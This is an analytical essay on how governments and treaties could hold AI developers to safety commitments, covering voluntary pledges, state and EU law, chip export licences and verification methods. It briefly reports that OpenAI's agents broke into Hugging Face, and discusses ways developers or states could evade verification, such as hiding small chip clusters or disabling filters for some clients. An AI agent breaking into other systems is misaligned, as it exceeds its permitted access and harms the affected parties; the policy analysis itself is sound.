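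Access alone doesn't guarantee detection either. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. The evaluators who arrived in the autumn have months instead of days, but at the start of December they had yet to do most of their work.

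### Scoring the earlier pledges

Seven AI companies had already made joint voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. The number of signatories later rose to sixteen. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into specific criteria and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

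The method measures disclosure better than conduct. A company with excellent security that keeps the details secret, perhaps for good reason, gets no credit for it. A high score doesn't guarantee good conduct either. OpenAI led the ranking about a year before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite is hard to reconcile with this halt clause.

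*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published by then, using 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Companies generally failed to specify the capability level at which they would pause development. The study graded only the written frameworks, so a company that broke its commitments would not lose points.

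Some promises are easier to check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company set itself the goal of building an automated system that finds ways round its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and the company finished on 6 October 2026. The goal was specific and useful, although Anthropic chose it, judged the result and gave up no sales to achieve it.

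### Should companies be able to revise their promises?

The companies have good reasons for wanting to change their commitments. Nobody in 2023 knew which tests would still be informative in 2026, and a fixed list of safeguards can force engineers to spend time on precautions that no longer help. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its staff to test often at the expense of testing well. Competition is another reason, and it applies whether or not the science changes. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". An Anthropic board member described the old approach as being tied to the mast, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

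Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change within Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start. He prefers ambitious goals that the company can miss without breaking a promise. Downs and colleagues' work on treaties gives this view some support. If companies could never revise their promises, they would probably promise very little.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that Anthropic was right to admit in advance that it would not keep its earlier promises. But he argues that people had relied on them, and that breaking them makes it harder for developers to trust one another and for governments to trust developers. This loss of trust matters for the matching promises Anthropic now favours, because a rival has to believe that Anthropic will hold back next time.

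Both sides have a point, but about different parts of the promise. New evidence is a good reason to change a test or a list of safeguards. Competition is a weaker reason to cancel a promise to halt, because it was already a known problem in 2023. Such a promise is useful only if the company keeps it when halting would hurt its business. If the company can cancel it then, outsiders learn little from it about what the company will do.

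Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. It could instead give six months' notice before weakening a halt clause, and keep the old clause for any model already in training. Technical changes could still take effect at once. Rivals, staff and governments would then have time to object, and the company could not remove the clause just to release a model it had nearly finished.

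## Conditions that governments attach to AI developers

A developer can change a safety policy it wrote itself, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. A government can hold a developer to a promise more firmly if it controls something the developer wants, such as approval for a foreign investment, access to a large market or a supply of advanced chips. But in the autumn of 2026 governments signed two much-publicised texts with AI developers that made none of these benefits depend on the developers keeping their promises.

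### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A law firm's briefing, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), lists the four layers of control it describes:

- the company monitors its models in training and deployment for dangerous abilities, and prevents them from breaking into other systems;
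- an internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

This is a sensible design, but the wording is weak. The signatories write that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* wrongly describes the layers as mandatory, but it also quotes a firmer line, "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which gives no date. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. According to PYMNTS, it also carries no penalties and lets companies keep their audit results private. A company could hire a friendly auditor in 2029, hide the report and still claim to have met its commitment.

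The accord closely resembles the pledges that President Joe Biden obtained in 2023. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, sees it as an advance in one respect, because outside experts would work inside the companies and could raise the alarm. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told him that Biden's officials knew pledges alone would not be enough. Biden therefore followed them with an executive order, which Trump later overrode.

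Trump had already tried a voluntary scheme in June 2026. He ordered intelligence and security agencies to develop secret tests of AI models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which the government would review a model before release. Developers can decline the review, which an article in Just Security calls the order's main flaw.

The companies used the word "will" only about meeting regularly to agree on standards. Even these meetings may carry legal risk. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing developers of coordinating to "pace" AI. Developers may therefore need a law that permits them to make matching promises to hold back models.

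### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, several governments and companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) at the initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Some of its commitments use much stronger verbs than others.

| Who | Operative words | What they apply to |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | "commit to disclose" | Models' capabilities, limitations and known risks |
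| Developers | "commit to implement" | Ways of shutting down models under their control, including in training and internal use |
| Developers | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk, support" | Evaluation by qualified independent experts |
| Developers | "acknowledge" | The risk that people remove a model's safeguards |
| Policy makers | "recognize the need" | Laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage |
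| Policy makers | "commit to offer" | Confidential channels for whistleblowers |
| All signatories | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | Safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised |

The promise about shutting down models is probably the most useful, because it covers models that a company uses only internally. The promise in the last row requires something of signatories only in countries whose authorities have standards, though it sounds the strictest.

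The French presidency's announcement included neither a timetable nor sanctions, according to Libnanews (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to anything in the statement, but that it would never work without "teeth" and regulators to follow it up.

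Official copies of the declaration differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas that need immediate results, while the Dutch government's copy, dated a day later, adds verification. Before signing a treaty, the parties would have had to agree on whether to include it.

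Public promises like these can still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company might break the law by falsely telling customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls, but it would be much harder to pursue a company that promised to use an auditor and then openly abandoned the plan.

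### What a security agreement looks like

The United States already attaches enforceable conditions to some foreign investments. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments in American businesses. If a deal would create a security risk, the committee can permit it on condition that the companies sign an agreement to reduce the risk. If they refuse, the president can block the deal.

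Connor Martin, whose team at CFIUS negotiated such agreements, sets out the legal tests for them in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. An agreement must be:

- *effective*, so that keeping it would actually deal with the risk;
- *verifiable*, so that someone can establish whether the company has done what it promised;
- *monitorable*, so that the government can keep checking as time passes;
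- *enforceable*, so that a breach has consequences.

In 2018 T-Mobile US, controlled by Germany's Deutsche Telekom, signed a security agreement to win approval for its merger with a rival, Sprint. The merger closed in April 2020. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States found that between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data and failed to report some of the incidents promptly. It fined the company $60 million and made the penalty public in 2024.

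T-Mobile broke its promises after it had received its reward, approval of a merger worth some $26 billion, and was fined about 0.2% of that amount. But the maximum fine for breaching such an agreement can reach the value of the transaction, and in serious cases the committee can reopen its review, which can end with an order to sell the business. A company's reward is therefore never quite as secure as Slovakia's EU membership was.

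Martin thinks the White House accord fails these tests because it neither compels the companies to act nor changes their commercial reasons for pressing ahead. He writes that a government lawyer would immediately strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise worded that way. The accord also fails on monitoring, since companies do not have to send their audits to any official.

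A stronger version would not be hard to draft. A company could promise that by 1 March 2027 it "shall" give a government-approved auditor access to a listed set of systems, and that the auditor "shall" send its findings to a named agency within 30 days. An official could tell on 2 March whether the company had kept the first promise. It would be harder to find something the government could withhold if the company had broken it.

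CFIUS can't impose such conditions on most of the industry. It deals only with risks that arise from foreign investment, so a developer that raises all its money at home doesn't have to sign an agreement with it. Even when a foreign fund buys a stake, the committee could justify limits on the fund's access to a model's weights much more easily than general rules about when the developer may release the model.

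### State laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

Three American states have instead started from the safety frameworks that companies were already publishing. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and must not make false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 2027.

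| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing operations used in training | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 |
| Developer's size | Strictest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Above $500 million in yearly revenue | No minimum |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
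| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can now take a developer to court for ignoring the promises in its own framework.

However, developers choose the thresholds and safeguards that SB 53 requires them to describe. They may also weaken them, provided they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of a material change. A promise is therefore binding only until the company changes it. Companies may also keep their legal duties separate from their wider policies. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the California law in December 2025, so a breach of its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy isn't necessarily a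 breach of SB 53.

Developers write their own frameworks, so vague wording also gives them a defence. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without the safeguards its framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards did not apply.

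The fines are also small relative to the companies' revenue. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. A prosecutor might find several violations in one episode, and losing in court would hurt a company's reputation, but the fine alone would hardly affect a decision about a major launch.

Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits of developers from 2028 to verify compliance. Under the other two state laws, officials depend largely on what the company reports and what whistleblowers reveal. Audits raise p, the chance of detecting a breach, most in areas that are hard for outsiders to observe, such as security against theft and the use of models inside the company. However, a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Crowell & Moring report that California has passed laws creating a process for validating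 AI auditors, which could make lenient auditors harder to find.

The states are under federal pressure not to regulate AI developers. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to make some federal broadband money conditional on a state having no AI laws that the department considered onerous.

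### Access to the EU market

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, is the closest match to the accession treaties. A developer that wants to sell its models to the EU's some 450 million people has to accept the EU's terms. The strictest terms apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if it took more than 10^25 computing operations to train. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

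The Act states these duties broadly, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how to fulfil them, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, and the Commission mainly checks whether it does so. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show by other means that it meets them, and it can expect more questions.

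Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere committed to the Code, as Mowshowitz recounts in *The Week in AI Governance*. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Mowshowitz thought the Code considerably strengthened the companies' existing commitments and provided a way to enforce them. Enforcement was weak for the first year because the Commission had said it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith.

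That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover.

Suppose that a developer with a turnover of €50 billion skips a required safeguard so that it can launch a month early, and that this raises its revenue by 5% for that month. It gains about €208 million. The maximum fine is €1.5 billion, so the developer should comply if

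p × 1,500 > 208, or p > 0.14.

A fine of a tenth of the maximum would be €150 million, and the launch would be profitable even if the Commission were certain to impose it. The EU's deterrent therefore depends heavily on whether companies expect large fines, and they won't know how large the fines will be until the Commission has imposed some.

The Commission is better placed to enforce conditions on AI developers than it was with Slovakia in 2009. It can fine a developer by its own decision, which the developer can then challenge in court, whereas fining Slovakia would have required two court cases. Slovakia also already had its EU membership, while a developer could lose future European revenue for as long as it sells there.

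It is harder to believe that the EU would shut out a leading model, because European companies, hospitals and public offices would lose a tool they had come to rely on. Developers can also choose to stay away. In 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its next models able to handle images in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The EU could more plausibly threaten a fine or an order to add a safeguard.

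By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, and cases of this kind can take years. Under a similar law on online platforms, it opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine on the company, €120 million, two years later. A developer that breaks the rules to gain a few months on its rivals could replace the model long before it is fined. Orders to restrict a model matter more than fines in such a case, if the Commission is willing to issue them quickly.

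The Act also leaves a gap before a model's release, when the danger may be greatest. It applies to models that companies place on the EU market, so a developer can probably use a more powerful model for its own research for months before most of the duties take effect.

### Licences for advanced chips

American companies design most of the advanced chips that AI developers need, and sellers often need a licence from the US Commerce Department to export them. The department can refuse the licence or attach conditions to it.

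In January 2026 the US Department of Commerce set terms for selling chips comparable to Nvidia's H200 to China. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first. The seller could send Chinese customers no more than half the volume of a product that it sold to American customers, and the buyers had to have security procedures to keep out unauthorised users. Two months earlier the department had approved chip sales to two AI developers, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips if it met strict security and reporting requirements.

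Export licences have some of the advantages of tranches because a developer needs new chips every few years, and the department can refuse the next shipment if the buyer has misused the last one. But the department can't easily take back chips already exported, and a buyer that expects to be cut off can stockpile, as Russia's customers did with CFCs before the production ban.

These conditions are meant to stop rivals and armed forces from getting computing power. They don't require G42 or a Chinese developer to test its models for dangerous abilities or to delay a release, although the department could add such terms. The rules may change soon. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026), a consultancy's study of how to export American AI securely, describes the present as a period between regulatory regimes, with the next one taking shape.

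### Will a government withhold anything from its own companies?

Governments have so far kept their strongest measures for foreigners, as one would expect if each wants its own companies to outcompete foreign rivals. American developers need no export licence to buy chips for data centres at home, CFIUS conditions apply only where there is foreign investment, and the EU's large fines would fall mostly on American companies.

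Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms of the White House accord as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. An opinion article in The Indian Express, *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, argues that this reflects more than one president's preference, because countries, like the companies, do not want to restrain themselves while their rivals press on. A government in this position would hurt itself by withholding anything, as Svensson's aid agencies would.

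Yet governments regulate other industries in which they want to lead. Sanger points out that American drug companies can't approve their own medicines and that Boeing can't certify its own aircraft. Strict approval may have helped these industries sell abroad, since foreign buyers could trust the products. But the comparison also suggests that it takes a disaster to get such rules. Congress didn't require drug makers to show that new medicines were safe until 1938, after one had killed more than 100 people.

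Different parts of a national government can also take different approaches. While the White House was praising self-policing, the FTC was investigating the same companies, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, promised strict enforcement of existing law. He is also a vice chair of the federal task force considering how liability law applies to AI. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover risk management and independent evaluation. California went further than any of these federal bodies, although it is home to most of the leading developers and has more to lose than any other state if they leave.

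Regulators can also influence AI developers through their customers. PYMNTS reports that the European Central Bank gave the largest banks in the eurozone until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against attacks that use AI. If supervisors later required banks to buy only from independently audited developers, other developers would lose sales even if no government banned their models.

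I think the objection is right about the American federal government at the end of 2026, but it is too broad. It can explain why California's fines are so low, but not why California passed the law at all. Governments with leading AI companies do impose conditions on them, and so far the penalties for breaking those conditions have been small.

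## Treaty proposals that would make AI deployment conditional

Governments reluctant to withhold anything from their own AI companies could still withhold chips and markets from one another, as members of the Montreal Protocol did with trade in CFCs. No treaty does this for AI yet, but researchers have proposed several. In September 2026, the leaders of twenty countries asked United Nations (UN) members to consider creating a body that could help verify compliance.

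### Three designs

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an organisation that certifies whole states. Certified states would trade freely in chips and AI products only with one another. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which developers of the largest models would have to pass audits. Two of the three work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival. The strictest draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much smarter than humans would probably kill everyone. The draft would ban the training of more powerful models, possibly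 for decades.

| | Trager and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises | States, which must license developers and data centres | States, which must have their largest developers audited | The United States, China and the states that join them |
| What triggers the duty | Training with more than about 10^24 computing operations | Training above a set amount of computing power | Approval needed above 10^22 operations, ban above 10^24 |
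| What outsiders lose | Chips, and members' markets for AI products | A separate question of incentives to join | Chips and the means of making them; sanctions and visa bans if needed |
| Who decides on a breach | The new organisation judges states, and national regulators judge companies | A network of AI safety institutes, which can pause development | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China |

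The certification scheme's chip controls look much stronger than its import ban, because a customs officer can count the chips in a crate but can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified state's model to design a pump. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

Trager and colleagues also suggest that a state be required to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it receives a certificate. Members would then punish an uncertified state unless someone acted to stop them, much as UN sanctions on Iran returned automatically. The drawback is that one departure can cause others. In the ozone example, joining became worthwhile once members made up more than 60% of a state's market. If members make up 75% and a market that accounts for 20% leaves, the remaining 55% is below the threshold, and other states have a reason to follow. They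 concede that a few key markets could set off such a cascade by leaving.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test models, stop development if they found the risks unacceptable. The evaluator METR does not have that power at Anthropic.

Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI systems, so their main condition applies to training and only indirectly to deployment. The limit is low enough that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as they would allow. They admit that their agreement would forgo useful technology, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry, and that there isn't yet the political will for it. The United States and China would be the only members of the Executive Council, so neither could easily have the other found in breach.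 Each would probably rely on the threat to resume training if the other did.

### The call by 22 leaders

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement at the United Nations in New York. The statement, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa.

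The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

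This call is a long way from a treaty. The signatories demand mandatory testing from companies, but only a law can make testing mandatory. The proposed institution would call a meeting when a model crossed a threshold, which is a much weaker power than deciding whether a breach had occurred. Hindustan Times (2026) notes that the call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. The call also doesn't explicitly suggest slowing AI down, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

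The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the call to keep artificial intelligence under human control. Italy and Poland were also missing at the launch, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Seven weeks later, however, France initiated the Paris declaration, which acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl).

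Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, as reported in Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb told Politico that he would also prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved. The IAEA refers violations to the Security Council, where China and the United States both have a veto, so an AI agency built the same way could do little against the two countries that matter most for AI.

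### Checking a deployment promise

In a full deployment commitment, the developer claims that it tested the model before release, that the released model is the one it tested, that the model's safeguards stay on, and that a withdrawn model stays withdrawn. Each of these claims needs a different kind of check.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI, meaning thousands of chips running for months.

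| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The chip logs traces of its activity for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but not yet secure enough against a hostile state |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Possible to add to existing chips, after more development |
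| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate the total computing done and re-run samples of the declared work | Possible to add to existing chips, after more development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Nearly ready |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on one another's projects | In use, but other countries may not believe the findings |

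The layers are supposed to back each other up. Suppose that each of the three that rely on people has a 40% chance of exposing a breach. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.6^3 ≈ 0.78,

which is close to the 0.8 in the first section's model. They may not be fully independent, though. A government that hides a project among a few loyal staff defeats the whistleblower programme and the interviews together.

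Outside evaluators can run the tests themselves to establish that a developer tested a model. Interpreting the results is much harder. Scholefield and colleagues explain that changing the wording of a test question can change the score significantly, and that nobody can list every way a model might cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute says its evaluations can't certify that a model is safe. A model that can't answer hard biology questions probably wouldn't help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them isn't necessarily dangerous.

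One suggestion is to use tests that policymakers could not easily dismiss, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a weapon. Another is to require developers to prove that their models are safe. Until such proof is possible, treaty members can more easily punish a developer for releasing a model without testing it than for releasing a dangerous one.

An inspector can check that the released model is the tested one by comparing their fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the models' weights. Changing a single weight almost certainly changes the fingerprint. A chip with a secure area can calculate the fingerprint and run the tests without showing the weights to the evaluator. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected simple versions of this soon, but doubted that existing chips could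 withstand tampering by a well-resourced state. Developers often update their models, and each update changes the fingerprint, so the agreement has to state which changes require a new test.

A fingerprint of the model's weights does not show whether its safeguards are on, because some safeguards, such as the filters that block dangerous requests, are separate programs. Inspectors could pose as customers and send forbidden requests, but the developer might switch the filters off only for certain clients or for its own staff. A complete check would have to cover every running copy of the model. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a model is safe under stated conditions, fails if some copies run under other conditions. Scher and Thiergart call such monitoring critical but difficult. They consider most of the methods they studied years from being ready, although physical inspection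 of data centres can often take their place.

### Withdrawing a model and closing a reactor

A developer can easily copy a model, which Slovakia could not have done with its Bohunice reactor. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up 1,000 gigabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive.

Deleting the weights would be the closest equivalent to removing a reactor's turbines, but inspectors can only watch the developer delete the copies they know about. The developer would still have its data, software and experienced staff, so it could train a similar model, probably more cheaply than the first time. Withdrawing a model without deleting it is even easier to undo, so it does almost nothing to lower C.

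A better approach, which Scher and Thiergart consider promising, is to keep the weights inside a closely monitored data centre from the start. Limiting how fast data can leave the building would slow any theft. A service that sends out 100,000 words a second, at six bytes each, needs a connection of 0.6 megabytes a second. Copying 1,000 gigabytes of weights through that connection would take 19 days, even if a thief used all of its capacity and left none for customers.

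*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes building the rules into the hardware. A processor sealed against tampering would supervise each AI chip and could confirm what the chip had done or block forbidden uses. Rival blocs could each make one of the processors in a device, which would lock if the two disagreed. Someone would have to compromise many of these devices to train an illegal model, but only a few to break the rules on deployment, and compromising a single one might be enough to extract a model.

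Their proposed factory checks show why this matters. Inspectors would examine one device in every thousand very closely. If a manufacturer tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

If it tampered with only one, the chance is 0.1%. Checks that offer reasonable protection against illegal training offer almost none against a leak.

Running a stolen copy also takes little hardware. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in total, outside monitored sites. At 80 gigabytes each, 16 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run the model above for a small group of users.

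Inspectors can verify that a developer has withdrawn a model from the public, because millions of customers would notice if it came back and serving them takes a lot of chips. No current method can verify that nobody is using the model in private.

### When hidden chips become too few to find

Every agreement of this kind assumes that inspectors know where the chips are. In *How to Catch a GPU* (a GPU is the usual kind of AI chip), Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under control. This creates three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, making sure that new chips go only to those sites, and finding chips that are already hidden.

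For each task, they look for the enforcement breaking point, the level of required computing power at which a policy stops working. This matters because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing power, so an agreement must control smaller and smaller groups of chips.

Inspectors should still be able to prevent violations at monitored sites, because they can cut the power as a last resort. New chips are also fairly easy to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

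Finding hidden chips is the first task to fail, because small sites are hard to identify from satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building, so satellites can usually spot it. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every site below that.

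Koopmanschap and Barten measure their breaking point in chips, but treaties usually set thresholds in computing operations. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the training time in seconds is roughly the threshold divided by (the number of chips × 4 × 10^14).

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
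| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |

A thousand hidden chips could exceed a limit of 10^24 operations within a month, and satellites would probably miss them. Reaching 10^26 within a year would require a site large enough for satellites to see. But a limit of 10^26 would have to fall as algorithms improved. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, the limit would have to drop to 10^25 in a little over three years, and to 10^24 in under seven, to cover the same ability.

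The figure of 10,000 chips could be too high or too low. It rests on a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but a state that deliberately hid a site might conceal more than 10,000 chips. Deployment is harder to detect than training because running a finished model takes far fewer chips.

### One condition, from text to sanction

The following condition is invented, but most of its parts resemble arrangements that governments have used or researchers have proposed. A state that makes no advanced chips wants to buy 100,000 of them, and the exporting states agree on these terms:

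1. *Threshold.* No developer in the buying state may deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, for customers or for internal use, without a certificate.
2. *Certifier.* Two AI safety institutes from other countries, chosen by lot, test the model within 60 days. The certificate records the fingerprints of the model and its safeguards.
3. *Tranches.* The exporters deliver 25,000 chips every six months, each time after the certifier has confirmed that every covered model in use matches its certificate.
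4. *Emergency clause.* The state may use an uncertified model for up to 30 days, for example to fight off a cyberattack. No chips arrive during that time.
5. *Automatic penalty.* If the certifier reports a breach, deliveries stop after 14 days unless two-thirds of the exporting states vote to continue them.

A breach here means using a model without a valid certificate. The certifier doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous, so the parties avoid the kind of argument Austria and the Czech Republic had over Temelín's pipes. The emergency clause gives the state time but no chips, so the state has less reason to invent an emergency.

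The first section's test is whether p × L > C. Suppose the chips are worth 100 to the buying state, or 25 per delivery. As before, keeping the promise costs 30, and a detected breach costs 20 on top of any lost deliveries. Suppose also that the certifier has an 80% chance of detecting an uncertified model that is open to the public and a 20% chance of detecting one used internally.

| Deliveries received | Value still to come | Expected loss, public use | Expected loss, internal use |
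|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 76 | 19 |
| 2 | 50 | 56 | 14 |
| 3 | 25 | 36 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 4 |

For public use, the expected loss stays above 30 until the last delivery. The state then has all its chips, and the condition fails for the same reason the EU's leverage over Slovakia weakened after 2004. The condition never works for internal use.

Competition can make the condition fail sooner. If a rival's upcoming release of a similar model raises the cost of waiting to 60, the condition fails after the second delivery, when the expected loss is 56.

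The automatic penalty helps when the exporters are reluctant to act. If the buyer thinks they would act on only half of the breaches they detect, the expected loss after three deliveries drops from 36 to 18, and the promise fails. If the automatic penalty raises that share to nine in ten, the expected loss is 32.4, which is just enough for the promise to hold.

The exporters would still have something to withhold after the last delivery if they sold chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence. But foreigners could then shut down the buyer's data centres. Aarne and Petrie note that one bloc might exploit deliberate flaws in such a licensing mechanism to restrict another bloc's chips. A careful buyer would pay less for these chips or look for another supplier, and either would reduce what the exporters could threaten to take away.

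### Secrecy, absent powers and speed

Governments may refuse inspections because they fear espionage. Trager and colleagues write that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to discover technological secrets, so they propose that national regulators deal with companies while the international body checks only whether each state's system works. This protects secrets, but a national regulator may favor its own industry, as Bosnian authorities did when they declined to fine a government-owned utility. Secure chips might one day let foreign inspectors check a model without seeing it. Until then, more secrecy generally means a lower p. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a state could try to avoid it by giving a model to its army.

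The absence of the United States and China is a more serious problem. Other exporters in the worked condition could not deliver many advanced chips without American consent, and nobody could threaten to cut off the United States. The Netherlands signed the September call and is home to ASML, which gives the signatories some influence over chip production, but using it against the United States would be a drastic step for a small ally.

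Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group of states and letting others join. The ozone trade ban became more effective as more states joined, but it had American support from the beginning. An AI agreement without the two leading powers could control which models its members' citizens use, roughly as the EU's AI Act does, but it could not limit what the leading developers build and use at home.

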